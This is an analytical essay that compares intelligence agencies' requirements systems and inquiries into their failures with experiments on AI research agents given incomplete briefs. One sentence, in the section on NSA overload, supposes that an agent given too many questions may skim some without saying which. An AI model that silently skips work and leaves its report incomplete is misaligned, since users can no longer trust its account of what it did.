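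The agencies under review questioned the reviewers' standing. A division chief at the DIA asked, "Who are all these anonymous people?" The reviewers had rated the CIA's daily the best of the three regular publications and found the most problems in the DIA's notices. Their chief was a CIA officer, though his staff came from several agencies. A Treasury official found the first issue of the reviewers' journal "too self-congratulatory", but the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau found the second issue useful. The reviewers had used "filler" for what they guessed a policymaker would find useless, and the agencies' representatives agreed that an evaluation should reflect customers' views and not merely those of intelligence officers.

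### Whether the agencies changed course

After the programme's first full year, the U.S. Senate committee found it difficult to identify many activities that had changed because of the questions. The DIA wrote its collection requests first and linked them to the questions later, "somewhat as an afterthought". The CIA's Directorate of Operations, which ran its spies, decided not to divert effort to a question unless it fell within the directorate's own objectives. Both cited the questions to justify their operations and budgets, but the committee saw no sign that they were shaping their programmes to fit the questions. The Defense Department produced more than 1,000 key questions of its own.

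The spies had a reasonable excuse, because recruiting an agent takes so long that they could not fill a near-term gap unless they already had a source in place. Only 7% of the reports from the DIA's attachés, the military officers at embassies, responded to the questions. Those 2,111 reports, out of an implied total of about 30,000, touched on only 34 of the 69 questions. The DIA replied, also reasonably, that attachés had access to particular kinds of information and that it would be unfair to expect them to answer everything.

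The 7% figure is hard to reconcile with another of the committee's criticisms, that the questions left out few topics. If the questions covered nearly everything, more of the attachés' reports should have matched one by chance. The committee may have meant only the topics that mattered in Washington, and much of the attachés' reporting may have been routine news about local armies.

The committee considered the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, the only agency to have made a serious effort. About 70% of the NSA's requirements and half of its operations and maintenance budget related to the key questions. Its director, Lew Allen, told the other agencies they should treat the questions as requirements, and he wanted the strategy reports to give collectors in the field more detailed instructions.

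Allen's attitude supports that view better than the percentages do. The committee doesn't say what share of the NSA's requirements already matched these subjects in 1973, so we can't tell how much it rose. The questions could account for a rise of only five points if the share was already 65%, but as many as forty if it was 30%. The earlier share may have been high, because Colby deliberately chose some subjects on which agencies were already spending heavily.

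A research agent's report can create the same uncertainty. It may have a section for each of the manager's questions even though the agent would have run the same searches without them. She could test this by running the agent a few times with the questions and a few times with only the general goal, then comparing the searches. The repeats are necessary because agents also vary from run to run.

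The committee blamed the disappointing results mainly on Colby's lack of power over other agencies' budgets. This adequately explains the DIA's behaviour, but the Directorate of Operations was part of the CIA, whose budget Colby controlled. The time it takes to recruit spies and the directorate's preference for its own objectives probably mattered there too.

### Why the evaluation could not guide budgets

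The evaluation was much weaker than the forms suggested. The National Intelligence Officers had no staff for an independent review. According to the U.S. Senate committee, they rated the agencies' performance without asking what the collectors had done or spent, and took the collectors' word on whether something had happened. They also had no way to keep their judgements consistent, so one officer's "substantially satisfied" could have been another's "partially satisfied".

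The cost figures were no better. The DIA assumed that 60% of its attaché budget went on collection and multiplied this by the share of reports that responded to a key question:

C = 0.6 × B × r,

where C is the cost of work on the questions, B is the attaché budget and r is the share of reports. The answer was $1.3 million. With r at 7%, this implies a budget of about $31 million. The formula treats every report as equally expensive. If an attaché wrote nine routine reports in a week and then spent three months on a tenth that answered a key question, the DIA would count only a tenth of his collection costs towards it.

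The Directorate of Operations estimated the hours its people had spent and multiplied them by an average hourly cost. The State Department gave no collection costs, because it did not regard diplomats' reports as intelligence collection. Nobody could add or compare these figures.

Colby was partly responsible. He called evaluation and accountability the key ingredients of the process, and wanted to know how much manpower, language skill and money had gone into each result. But he told one manager to reply "in whatever format you decide", so that the work would fit existing reporting systems. This was probably a sensible way to get cooperation from people he could not command, but it made the answers hard to compare.

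Someone who uses an AI agent can avoid part of this problem if the software keeps its own record of every search and its cost, because she then doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of what it did. She would still have to judge whether the answer was any good.

### How the programme faded

President Ford replaced Colby with George H. W. Bush in January 1976. According to Marchio, the key questions, product reviews and studies of past failures all lost importance in the reorganisation that followed. Colby's deputy Samuel Wilson, who had championed the reviews, left in April, and the division's chief retired in June. The review journal published its third and last issue in August. Its new head, Fritz Ermarth, explained that his office had other priorities and too few people to continue.

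Marchio gives further reasons why the reviews ended. The agencies had resisted them from the start, and nobody approved the division's charter. Congressional investigations took up the staff's time in 1975, and the accompanying leaks made officials reluctant to put more criticism in writing. Colby had expected the programme to improve with practice, but it lost its sponsor before anyone could see whether it would.

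The programme did have defenders. In a letter that the CIA later released, Colby told President Nixon that the questions had met with "general acceptance", but he wrote it before the agencies had done much about them. The U.S. Senate committee called the idea imaginative and credited the programme with letting customers state their priorities, bringing collection managers together and showing the director much more about how the agencies spent their effort. Ermarth said the reviews had encouraged "a self-critical spirit".

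Marchio considers the reviews a lost opportunity. He later did similar evaluation work for the Director of National Intelligence, so he has some reason to think well of such work. He cites a December 1978 study that found the agencies still lacked meaningful feedback from users and had no data to justify their programmes. This shows that the problems outlasted Colby's programme, but not that the programme would have solved them.

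### Priority intelligence requirements in Army exercises

Unlike Colby, a division commander has the authority to give his own collectors orders. Even so, Army trainers have found some of the same faults. Cline and colleagues draw on observations from the Mission Command Training Program, which runs exercises for senior headquarters. Cline works for the program as an observer and coach.

Reviews of requirements systems report that priority intelligence requirements (PIRs) are often too broad to guide an analyst's daily work. Staffs rarely update them, even when the enemy's situation is changing quickly, and too often leave them to a single section of the intelligence staff. The results include duplicated work, unfocused collection and more information than the staff can handle. In a large war, collection managers often lack the people for all their duties, so they need help to keep writing,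 revising and assessing PIRs.

Besides splitting the writing between analysts and collection specialists, Cline and colleagues would give planners and the current operations staff a part:

| Group | Its part | Why this group |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence planners | Tie PIRs to the commander's decisions from the start | They know the plan best |
| The fusion cell, which combines reports from all sources | Write and revise PIRs and indicators | It usually has the most people and follows the enemy's situation |
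| Specialists in one kind of collection | Write specific information requirements | They know the technical details |
| Collection managers | Oversee the process and task collectors | They know what collectors can do |
| Current operations staff | Check whether collection is helping | They see it as it happens |

Two section chiefs would approve each PIR before the senior intelligence officer reviewed it. Units would write these roles into their standing procedures and train everyone involved. This should produce better questions, but each extra group and approval could also slow updates. Cline and colleagues do not discuss this risk, although slow updates are one of the faults they want to fix.

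Two roles in this arrangement would suit a manager with an AI agent. She is the planner, because only she knows what she is deciding. She also needs to do the current operations staff's job of reviewing the questions while the agent works, since a discovery in the first hour may make half of them pointless.

Cline and colleagues don't say how many staffs they or their colleagues observed, or what proportion made each mistake. Their sources on the consequences of poor PIRs are the training programme's reports for fiscal years 2022 and 2023 and two Army handbooks from the same period. The repetition suggests that the faults persist, but looking for faults is part of a coach's job, and coaches may have learned to look for these. The exercises are also practice, so headquarters may do better or worse in a real war.

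Neither of these reviews compared people who used formal requirements with people who did not. The DIA was the closest thing to a comparison group for Colby's programme, because it mostly ignored the questions, but its attachés and the NSA's listening stations did such different work that comparing their results would be little help in judging the questions. The Army could run a fairer test, because it can repeat an exercise. It could give one group of staffs a scenario with carefully written PIRs that they revised every day, and give another group the same scenario with only the commander's intent in plain words. Without such a test, we can't rule out that vague PIRs are mainly a symptom of weak staffs, which would have made poor decisions even with better questions.

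## What inquiries into intelligence failures found

Colby's first Key Intelligence Questions, sent out on 9 January 1974, covered the spread of nuclear weapons. On 18 May India tested a nuclear device, and no American agency had warned of it. Investigators then looked back at what collectors had been asked to find. Official inquiries into later failures have done the same, with access to secret files and the people involved. Those inquiries could also attribute a failure to causes other than requirements.

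### India's nuclear test

The intelligence agencies' own staff wrote a post-mortem within two months. The next year, a House committee led by Otis Pike examined the same failure. The House voted to withhold the committee's report, but most of it leaked to the *Village Voice*, and the full text appeared in the United States as the House Select Committee on Intelligence's *The Unexpurgated Pike Report* (1992). The report was hostile to the agencies, and Henry Kissinger accused the committee of distorting secret material. But the report's pages on India rely largely on the agencies' post-mortem, and the part of the post-mortem that is now public supports them. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) describes the post-mortem.

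In 1972 American intelligence picked up 26 reports that India would soon test a nuclear device, or could if its government chose to. Between that August and the test it picked up two more, and nobody properly followed up either. The scholar George Perkovich thinks Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved the final preparations in September 1972, which would mean the reports nearly stopped just as there was more to find.

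The requirements dealt mostly with India's capabilities, not its intentions. But analysts already knew a good deal about the capabilities. In August 1972 they estimated that India could produce a device within a year of deciding to, and perhaps within days. They didn't know whether Gandhi had decided. This was harder to find out because few people in India knew, but there were some signs. In April 1973 John Pinajian, an American nuclear scientist posted to India, suspected a test because officials were keeping him away from important people and laboratories. According to the post-mortem, the agencies should have taken his suspicion into account.

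Although proliferation was one of Colby's questions, the House Select Committee on Intelligence found that the CIA's list of nuclear priorities did not mention India and that military attachés had no clear instructions on proliferation. An important question had received no priority from the national objective it served, which is the reverse of Heffter's complaint that trivial questions inherited a high rank from such objectives. Colby's list had been out for only four months, however, so this was hardly a fair test of it.

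The agencies had also asked for satellite photographs of India, partly to watch for a test. They received the photographs, but nobody asked the photo analysts to look for signs of a test. After the explosion, the analysts found the test site in pictures taken beforehand. In the Army's terms, the staff had written the requirement and the collector had met it, but nobody compared the report with the question. An AI agent could make the same mistake by downloading a company's accounts and never opening the file.

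The post-mortem blamed low priority and poor communication, both between intelligence collectors and analysts and among the analysts themselves. The analysts also assumed that someone else was mainly responsible for producing hard evidence of what India intended. Colby thought policymakers deserved some of the blame because they had largely ignored the warnings in earlier estimates, a point the Pike Committee found interesting. A study of how to discourage a test had sat on Kissinger's desk since September 1972. Policymakers might therefore have failed to act on a warning even if better collection had produced one.

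Two years later, the Intelligence Community Staff's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Intelligence Community* (1976) found that the people who set collection priorities still weren't sure how much policymakers cared about proliferation.

### Portugal, where nobody had asked

Less than a month before the Indian test, junior officers overthrew the government of Portugal. The American defence attaché in Lisbon had reported in November 1973 that 860 army captains had signed a petition of complaint, but concluded that they did not intend a revolution. Nobody in Washington had told him to look for unrest in the Portuguese army. The official in charge of attachés, Samuel Wilson, had no power to assign them such tasks.

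Wilson, who later became Colby's deputy, nevertheless told the House Select Committee on Intelligence that the attachés' work had been "generally satisfactory and responsive to requirements". The committee found this disturbing, but he may have been right that the work met the requirements. A collector can answer every question on a list and still miss a coup if none of the questions is about one.

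A better list might not have been enough. Headquarters had twice urged the six Lisbon attachés to travel more and go to fewer diplomatic parties, but only the most junior made much effort to look further.

### A ranked list and the countries at the bottom

President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 35 in March 1995 to tell intelligence agencies what mattered most after the Cold War. The text is secret, but *PDD-35 Intelligence Requirements*, by the Federation of American Scientists, reconstructs an outline from published reports. The directive ranked subjects in tiers from 0, for warning and crises, to 4, for countries of almost no interest to the United States. It also named some targets on which the agencies would not collect intelligence.

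A year later, staff of the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence warned in *IC21* (1996) that this ranking was pulling collectors and analysts away from the lower tiers. The directive stated that it was not a complete list of requirements, but agencies were rushing to work on the top subjects, even when they were better equipped for others, and assuming that "someone else" was watching the rest. That "someone else" was usually the State Department or the government's foreign broadcast monitors, which were also facing cuts.

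The staff feared another Somalia or Rwanda, a country with little or no coverage that suddenly became a top priority. Both of those crises began before 1995, so the directive can't have caused them. The staff's warning was a reasonable prediction about how people respond to rankings, but they gave no figures for how much coverage the lower tiers had lost.

They proposed that the agencies keep a basic watch on every country, with a named office responsible for each low-ranked one. The manager could similarly rank her questions and reserve a tenth of the agent's time for anything odd that the questions don't cover.

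A high rank does not guarantee success either. India tested nuclear weapons again in May 1998 and again surprised U.S. intelligence agencies, although proliferation was by then one of the U.S. government's main concerns. Best (1998) explains in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* that in late 1995 the agencies had spotted preparations for a test. Diplomatic protests probably persuaded India to stop, but they may also have shown India what satellites could see. In 1998 the Indians hid their work better, and the agencies were checking the site regularly but not constantly.

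David Jeremiah, the retired admiral who led the official review, found that the agencies were taking more pictures than they could study, much as they had in 1974. He also blamed analysts' assumptions. India's new ruling party had promised in its manifesto to "induct" nuclear weapons, but analysts tended to dismiss actions that seemed irrational to them.

### Two hundred thousand things to find out

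The House and Senate Intelligence Committees' *Joint Inquiry into Intelligence Community Activities* (2002), which investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, contains the best-known figures on overload. By the day of the attacks, the NSA had about 1,500 formal requirements, which covered "virtually every situation and target". From these it had developed almost 200,000 essential elements of information, the narrower facts that its customers wanted.

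That is about 133 elements for each requirement. An analyst reading one element a minute, forty hours a week, would need about 83 weeks to read every element. The figures cover all of the NSA's work, not just terrorism, and the committees do not say how many entries were duplicates or out of date.

NSA analysts told the committees that they understood the broad priorities and worked on whatever was practicable that day. This was probably the only way to get anything done, but it left them to decide largely for themselves which priorities to pursue. Some said that competing demands kept them from looking as deeply as they wanted.

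The committees traced much of the overload to Directive 35. The directive required a yearly review, but as terrorism and other threats grew in the late 1990s, nobody moved any priority down from the top tier to make room. The top of the ranking was also crowded, with Tiers 1A and 1B below Tier 0. Many officials told the committees that the ranking was too broad to be meaningful.

The committees blamed the requirements system along with falling budgets and a reliance on emergency funding. They also found that agencies failed to use or share information they already had. In March 2000 CIA headquarters received a cable with the information that Nawaf al-Hazmi, later one of the hijackers, had travelled to the United States. It was marked "information only", and George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, testified that nobody read it at the time. The collectors had already obtained the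 information, so a better requirement would not have helped unless it also gave someone time to read the cable. A former head of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center blamed the amount of other work, which is plausible because the centre put about 150 people on watchlists that month, but he was explaining a failure by his own staff.

The problem lasted beyond 2001. In 2005 a presidential commission on weapons intelligence, led by Judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb, wrote in its *Overview* that the agencies were overwhelmed by demands for current intelligence.

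If a manager gives an AI agent 200 questions and two hours, the agent has 36 seconds for each on average. It won't object to the length of the list, and it may not report which questions it skimmed.

### Iraq and questions that assume their answer

Before invading Iraq in March 2003, the American and British governments believed that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons. Searchers later found no stockpiles. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, the Silberman-Robb Commission concluded that American intelligence was "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about these weapons and Iraq's nuclear programme.

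The Silberman-Robb Commission's *List of Findings and Recommendations* (2005) mixes several kinds of fault. Sorting them gives a rough idea of how much the questions were to blame:

| Where the fault lay | What the commission found |
|---|---|
| The question | Analysts required proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. Collectors absorbed the analysts' view and tended to ignore reports against it. |
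| Sources | The Defense Department's human intelligence service did not even try to validate the source codenamed Curveball. |
| Analysis | Most agencies thought that aluminium tubes for rockets were for enriching uranium. Broad judgements rested on narrower ones without carrying their doubts forward. |
| Reporting | The main estimate of October 2002 did not make clear how heavily its claims about biological weapons depended on Curveball. |

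The commission called the effect on collectors "tunnel vision". Suppose an agency asks, "Where is Iraq hiding its chemical weapons?" A report that the weapons no longer exist doesn't answer the question, and the agency may take it as evidence that Iraq hides things well. The commission found that, for lack of imagination, the agencies never considered that Saddam might have destroyed his chemical and biological weapons after the 1991 Gulf War.

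A one-sided question also makes indicators look stronger than they are. The weight of a sign depends on a ratio:

L = P(E | W) / P(E | N),

where P(E | W) is the chance of seeing the sign E if Iraq has the weapons, and P(E | N) is the chance of seeing it if Iraq has none. When L is close to 1, the sign says almost nothing either way. The agencies relied heavily on a type of truck that they associated with moving chemical weapons. If such trucks turned up at 80% of weapons sites and 60% of ordinary chemical plants (invented figures), L would be only about 1.3. Collectors who have orders to find signs of weapons have little reason to visit ordinary plants, so they never learn the second number.

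Collecting more can make this worse. Analysts saw more activity at suspect chemical sites and took it as a sign of production, but the commission found that the satellites may just have been taking more pictures. If trucks visit a plant one day in four, four photographs taken on random days will show them once on average, and twelve will show them three times. Similarly, an AI agent that searches a supplier's name with the word "fraud" fifty times will find more accusations than one that searches five times.

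The commission did not blame the written requirements in any of its 27 numbered conclusions on Iraq. The fault in the first row of the table seems to have been in people's assumptions, which they might have made even if given a neutral question. The commission also doubted that closer attention to Iraqi politics would have changed the agencies' judgements on weapons. Even so, it recommended new boards to write requirements and check whether collectors responded to them, so it presumably thought the system could be improved.

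The commission concluded that the agencies had not changed their judgements under political pressure. Not everyone trusted it to decide this, because President Bush had set it up and chosen its leaders. According to *WMD Commission* (2014), an article in an intelligence studies journal, some people had wanted Congress to charter the commission and give it the power to subpoena witnesses.

The British inquiry, a Committee of Privy Counsellors led by the former senior civil servant Lord Butler, published its *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* in July 2004. According to the review, the committee's five members began with the assessments of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which advised ministers, and asked the agencies for all the intelligence behind them, including reports the agencies had rejected. They then compared the assessments with the intelligence, and both with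 what the searchers had found. This is a good way to catch a weak source or an overstated conclusion. It is less likely to catch a bad question, because it starts after the question has been asked and answered.

Butler's committee mostly found faults in sources and presentation. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004), the committee criticised over-reliance on questionable informants, whose reports the Secret Intelligence Service had not checked properly. It also criticised officials for not making the limits of the intelligence clear. One informant's reports about mobile laboratories had reached the service indirectly. The Independent explained that if the service had reported him correctly, the main evidence that Iraq had recently made stocks of biological agents would have disappeared.

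The word "requirements" has a different meaning in the British case. The "Requirements" side of the Secret Intelligence Service was responsible for validating intelligence. *A Critical Look at Britain's Spy Machinery*, an article in the CIA's journal, reports that Butler had concerns about how well it did so. His concerns were about checking sources, whereas the Army validates a question before anyone collects intelligence on it. The article also reports that Butler thought most of the causes were specific to Iraq.

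The manager could make the same mistake by asking an AI agent to find out what her supplier is hiding. Clean accounts would then look like good concealment. She would do better to ask what an honest firm of that size would have in its records, and how the supplier's records differ.

### When collectors went further than leaders wanted

In 2013 the complaint was about too much collection. That October, after Edward Snowden's leaks began, *Der Spiegel* reported that the NSA had targeted the mobile phone of Angela Merkel, the German chancellor. The White House replied that it was not monitoring her communications and would not do so in future, but did not say whether it had done so before. German prosecutors later dropped an investigation because they did not think they could prove the case in court.

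President Obama had already asked five outside experts to review American surveillance. In December 2013 this President's Review Group published *Liberty and Security in a Changing World*, with 46 recommendations. The group recommended that senior officials approve every sensitive requirement and the methods for meeting it. These officials would review the top two tiers of the national priorities and any lower requirement they considered sensitive. Answering even a low-ranked question can do serious diplomatic harm if it means tapping an ally's phone.

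The group proposed that officials considering surveillance of a foreign leader ask whether it is needed to assess a significant threat, how close the two countries are, and whether the leader might be deceiving the United States. The group also wanted them to ask whether another source could supply the information and what would happen if the leader found out. The Army's tests of whether a requirement is necessary, feasible and complete omit that last question. A requirement can therefore pass all three tests and still be a mistake because of the harm that discovery would cause.

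The group wanted senior officials to approve sensitive requirements, but these officials are busy and seldom find time to state their needs. Obama's directive of January 2014 and the rules that followed dealt with some of these concerns. For an AI agent, the manager could name a few people and organisations, such as her largest customer, that it must not investigate without asking her. She could leave the rest to the agent, so the approvals would take little of her time.

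### Hindsight, successes and the price of another list

Inquiries usually begin because something went wrong. The Silberman-Robb Commission is a partial exception because it also examined Libya, where the agencies did better. They had correctly identified the nuclear equipment Libya had obtained, and their assessments of its missiles seem to have been generally accurate. Yet the commission still made the familiar complaint that shifting priorities and daily reporting left little time for important unanswered questions about Libya. Since this problem also occurred in a fairly successful case, it may not have caused the failures.

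Inquiries seldom examine requirements systems that work. The NSA's *Information Needs Management* (2003), an article in a leaked staff newsletter, describes one apparent success. Months of warning before the Iraq war gave the agency time to find out what its customers would need. In roughly the first month after 17 March 2003, it received only 29 new or modified requests, far fewer than it had feared. The agency was praising itself, and busy customers may have stopped asking for other reasons. If the account is right, the agencies planned the requirements for the campaign well but misjudged the weapons that were the main reason for it.

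Knowing the outcome also makes the right clue look obvious. Some of the reports about India in early 1972 predicted a nuclear test that January, and others predicted one later that year, but neither test happened. An agency that had issued a warning each time would have been wrong at least twice before it was right, and officials might have stopped listening. Officials seem to have stopped listening to warnings about Cyprus, where the Greek military regime backed a coup in July 1974. The House Select Committee on Intelligence heard State Department witnesses joke about how many times the Cyprus desk had predicted a coup.

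The biggest gap in the inquiries is that they often conclude a subject deserved more attention but rarely say what should have had less. The House and Senate Intelligence Committees came closest, because they recorded how hard it was to move resources. The NSA's director, Michael Hayden, tried to shift about $200 million into collecting modern communications, but only about a third of it stayed there because customers would not give up the reports they were used to.

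The inquiries' findings can also conflict. In 1996 the House staff wanted at least some coverage of every country, and in 2002 the committees complained about a list that covered nearly everything. Both could be right if basic coverage takes few resources, but nobody worked out how many it would take. Tenet moved about 800 analysts to the Yugoslav war in 1999, and assigning one analyst to each of a hundred quiet countries would have taken about an eighth of them. If that war had gone badly, an inquiry might well have asked why those hundred analysts were assigned to quiet countries.

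## Experiments on AI agents given incomplete or open-ended goals

Researchers can test how changing a question affects an AI agent, whereas inquiries can only guess whether a better question would have uncovered India's preparations in 1974. The most direct experiment is UNDERSPEC-DR, which Wen and colleagues published in October 2026. It measures how underspecification affects research agents. A brief is underspecified when it lacks information the agent needs to know what the customer wants.

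### What researchers left out of their first questions

Three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, spent two weeks putting questions from their own work to a small research agent called DR Tulu. If an answer disappointed them, they reworded the question and tried again until they were satisfied. This gave Wen and colleagues 203 pairs of first and final questions. In 176 of those pairs, the final question contained something the first had lacked:

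| What the first question lacked | Share of the 176 pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: the time, place, population or field | 45% | That the bleeding follows tonsil surgery |
| Terminology: the exact technical word or name | 37% | The species name, where the question says only "a fungus" |
| Preferences: what the answer should contain or look like | 33% | That it should compare strengths and weaknesses |

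About a fifth of the pairs lacked more than one of these. Scope largely overlaps with "when" and "where" on the Army's list for a complete requirement. The list has no entry for terminology, perhaps because the Army's staff and collectors share a vocabulary.

The percentages don't show how often people leave things out, because the participants shared only chats in which the first answer had failed. They also don't show that the researchers could have written the final question at the start, because someone may learn the right technical term from reading a disappointing report. This fits the view of Taylor and of Belkin's group that people often cannot say what they don't yet know.

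### How the agents did with fewer details

Wen and colleagues then took complete questions from three public test sets and had a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, remove or blur the same kinds of detail. Two of the researchers checked the rewrites and corrected some. To test how realistic the rewrites were, they asked another model to tell them from questions that people had typed. It was right 58% of the time on one attempt and 54% on another, a little better than guessing.

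Three agents answered both versions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each answer between 0 and 1 by how well it met the need in the original, complete question. These are the average scores for complete questions, followed by those for questions stripped of every kind of detail:

| Agent | ResearchQA | ScholarQA-Bench | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 → 0.29 | 0.48 → 0.31 | 0.46 → 0.26 |
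| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.61 → 0.22 | 0.52 → 0.38 | 0.39 → 0.21 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 → 0.33 | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.43 → 0.26 |

The agents' scores fell by between a quarter and two-thirds, and every drop in the table is statistically significant. Removing only the scope lowered DR Tulu's ResearchQA score from 0.79 to 0.62, and making only the technical terms vague lowered it to 0.57. Removing preferences usually lowered scores less, though only 27 of the 500 ResearchQA questions contained any.

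One question was about using nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Removing a detail did not always lower the score, however. On a question about methotrexate for moderate-to-severe eczema, DR Tulu scored a perfect 1.0 with or without the mention of severity.

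Some of this loss was unavoidable. An excellent answer about fungi in general will score badly if the hidden question concerns one species, and no agent could have guessed which. The scores are therefore better evidence of how much the missing words mattered than of whether the agents handled their absence badly. The experiment did not include a human expert answering the stripped questions without asking for clarification, which would have been a useful comparison.

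Wen and colleagues also conclude that agents with stronger research skills are more sensitive to incomplete questions, because the higher scorers generally lost more points. This conclusion is less convincing. On ResearchQA, all three agents lost 60% to 65% of their scores, and the weakest lost the largest share. On ScholarQA-Bench, the best agent lost the least.

### Sound citations for a different question

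Stripping the question hardly changed how often the agents' citations supported their claims. The share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them was 50.5% with the complete question and 50.9% with the stripped one for DR Tulu. For GPT-5.4 it fell from 70.9% to 68.8%, not a significant drop. Wen and colleagues found no sign that vague questions make agents fabricate more claims, but they checked only cited claims, and DR Tulu's citations were poor even with the complete question.

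This makes the problem hard for a customer to spot. Suppose the manager vetting a supplier forgets to say that she cares about its Polish subsidiary. She may receive a report on the parent company instead. She would probably check the report's references first, and might find nothing wrong with them.

The searches themselves became more diffuse. Using a language model to classify each step from one search to the next, Wen and colleagues found that all three agents moved sideways to another part of the topic more often and narrowed their searches less often. They also measured drift, the difference in meaning between the first search and the last:

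drift = 1 − cos(v₁, vₘ),

where v₁ and vₘ are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the two searches. The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, so a search that ends where it began has a drift of 0. Drift rose significantly for all three agents on the fully stripped questions.

The agents also found more documents they had not seen before, but they did not take more of their later search terms from these documents, and two agents took fewer. A larger share of the search words came from somewhere other than the user, the earlier searches or the documents. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents relied more on what they had learned in training. That is plausible, but a shorter question also gives an agent fewer words to reuse, so this share would probably rise anyway.

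### Few agents noticed the gap

When a question had a gap, the agents could ask the user about it, state an assumption and continue, or continue with no sign of noticing. On the fully stripped ResearchQA questions, GPT-5.4 continued with no sign of noticing in 74% of runs, DR Tulu in 87% and Tongyi in 93%. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 18% of runs, and the other two almost never did. But on DeepResearch Bench, DR Tulu stated an assumption about half the time. The published rates cover only stripped questions, so they don't show how often the agents would state assumptions about complete ones.

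In three of the four kinds of stripped question, answers with stated assumptions lost more of their score than answers that showed no awareness of the gap. The agents chose when to state their assumptions, so this result is not a reason to tell agents not to state them. Wen and colleagues point out that an agent may overlook a gap because it is small and easy to fill by guessing, and notice one that leaves it very unsure.

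Some invented figures show how far this can mislead. Suppose there are 100 questions with small gaps, which normally cost 10 points each, and 100 with large gaps, which cost 40. Suppose also that stating an assumption always saves 5 points. If the agent states one for 10 of the small gaps and 60 of the large ones, the average losses are

- with a stated assumption: (10 × 5 + 60 × 35) / 70 ≈ 31 points;
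- without one: (90 × 10 + 40 × 40) / 130 ≈ 19 points.

Stating assumptions looks 12 points worse even though it helped every time. The published comparison also pools three agents and three test sets, which differed both in how often agents stated assumptions and in how far scores fell. Researchers could settle the matter by telling an agent to state its assumptions on a random half of the questions. They would also need to count the benefit of letting the customer read and correct a stated assumption, which the present scores leave out.

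All these results come from modest systems. DR Tulu has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and Tongyi has 30 billion, both small by current standards. GPT-5.4 is a general model that used DR Tulu's tools, and every agent was limited to 15 tool calls per question. The experiments excluded commercial research products because they hide their intermediate searches. Those products may ask more often or guess better than the agents tested.

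The grading also relied on AI. People agreed closely with the model that sorted responses into asking, assuming and carrying on, but that check did not cover Gemini's scores for answer quality. Bias in those scores would matter less here than in many studies, because Gemini scored the answers to both versions of each question. But if Gemini tends to give higher scores to answers that repeat the checklist's vocabulary, the results would exaggerate the harm from removing technical terms.

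### Models that can see ambiguity and answer anyway

An agent might fail to ask a clarifying question because it cannot tell that information is missing, or because it can tell and answers anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to distinguish these two causes. They took 1,000 short factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. They asked ten models to answer the questions and, separately, to judge whether each one was ambiguous.

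When judging whether questions were ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones fairly well, often 60% to 80% of the time. But when responding to the questions, they gave an answer more than 95% of the time. Even the models that asked for clarification most, from Anthropic's Claude family, did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages improved their answers but made them ask even less often. A research agent continually retrieves similar passages, so it may become less likely to ask as it works.

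The title may overstate the models' ability to detect ambiguity. Many of them also called clear questions ambiguous, and a model that says "ambiguous" most of the time will catch most of the ambiguous questions even if it can't tell them from clear ones. The instruction to answer may also have discouraged the models from asking questions. The newest of the ten models is GPT-4.1, so the exact rates probably don't describe current products.

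If the pattern still holds, it might help for a user to first ask the agent what is unclear in her brief, and to have it start only after she has read the list. Some items will be false alarms, but she can ignore those quickly.

### What a few questions can recover

Software offers a cleaner test of asking clarifying questions, because a program can check the result. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) tested coding agents on 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. The agents received the full report, a vague summary, or the summary and access to a simulated user who knew the full report and would answer questions. GPT-4o wrote the summaries and played the user.

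All six models fixed significantly more bugs when they could ask questions, but none matched its own results with the complete reports. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with the full report, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached about 80%. Two weaker models, DeepSeek-v2 and Llama 3.1, reached 59% and 54%.

The simulated user was unusually helpful because it replied at once and could tell the agent which files to change, information missing even from the full report. A real person may not know the answer. The manager, for example, would not know which company register to search. The summaries also left out the code and error messages that people often include even in vague bug reports.

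The kind of questions a model asked seems to have mattered, as well as whether it asked any. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions, mostly on how the program should behave. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six and sometimes looked up information that the user had just given it. DeepSeek-v2 tended to ask about details of the code that a user would be unlikely to know, which was also the fault of the requirement about a Soviet plant in Bundy's example.

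### The cost of needless questions

In that experiment the agents had to ask. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues made it optional, most models could not tell a complete report from a vague one. These are the results when the instructions said that asking was critical to success:

| Model | Asked about a vague report | Asked about a complete one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 90% | 36% |
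| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% |

Half of the reports in the test were vague. For a user who normally writes good briefs, a larger share of the questions would be needless. If only 10 of her next 100 briefs lacked something important, then at the rates in the table, Claude Sonnet 4 would ask questions on about 8 of those 10 and about 3 of the other 90. Llama would ask questions on about 9 of the 10 and about 84 of the 90. She would probably stop reading Llama's questions, including the useful ones.

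A simple rule is to ask when

p × b > c,

where p is the chance that the brief lacks something important, b is what the answer would be worth if it does, and c is the cost of the interruption. This cost depends heavily on timing. A question that arrives while the manager is still at her desk takes her a minute. The same question at two in the morning can stop a run until nine, and if she needs the report by eight, even a perfect answer comes too late. That favours asking before the work begins, although an agent may need to look around first to learn which questions are worth asking, as the Sonnet models did.

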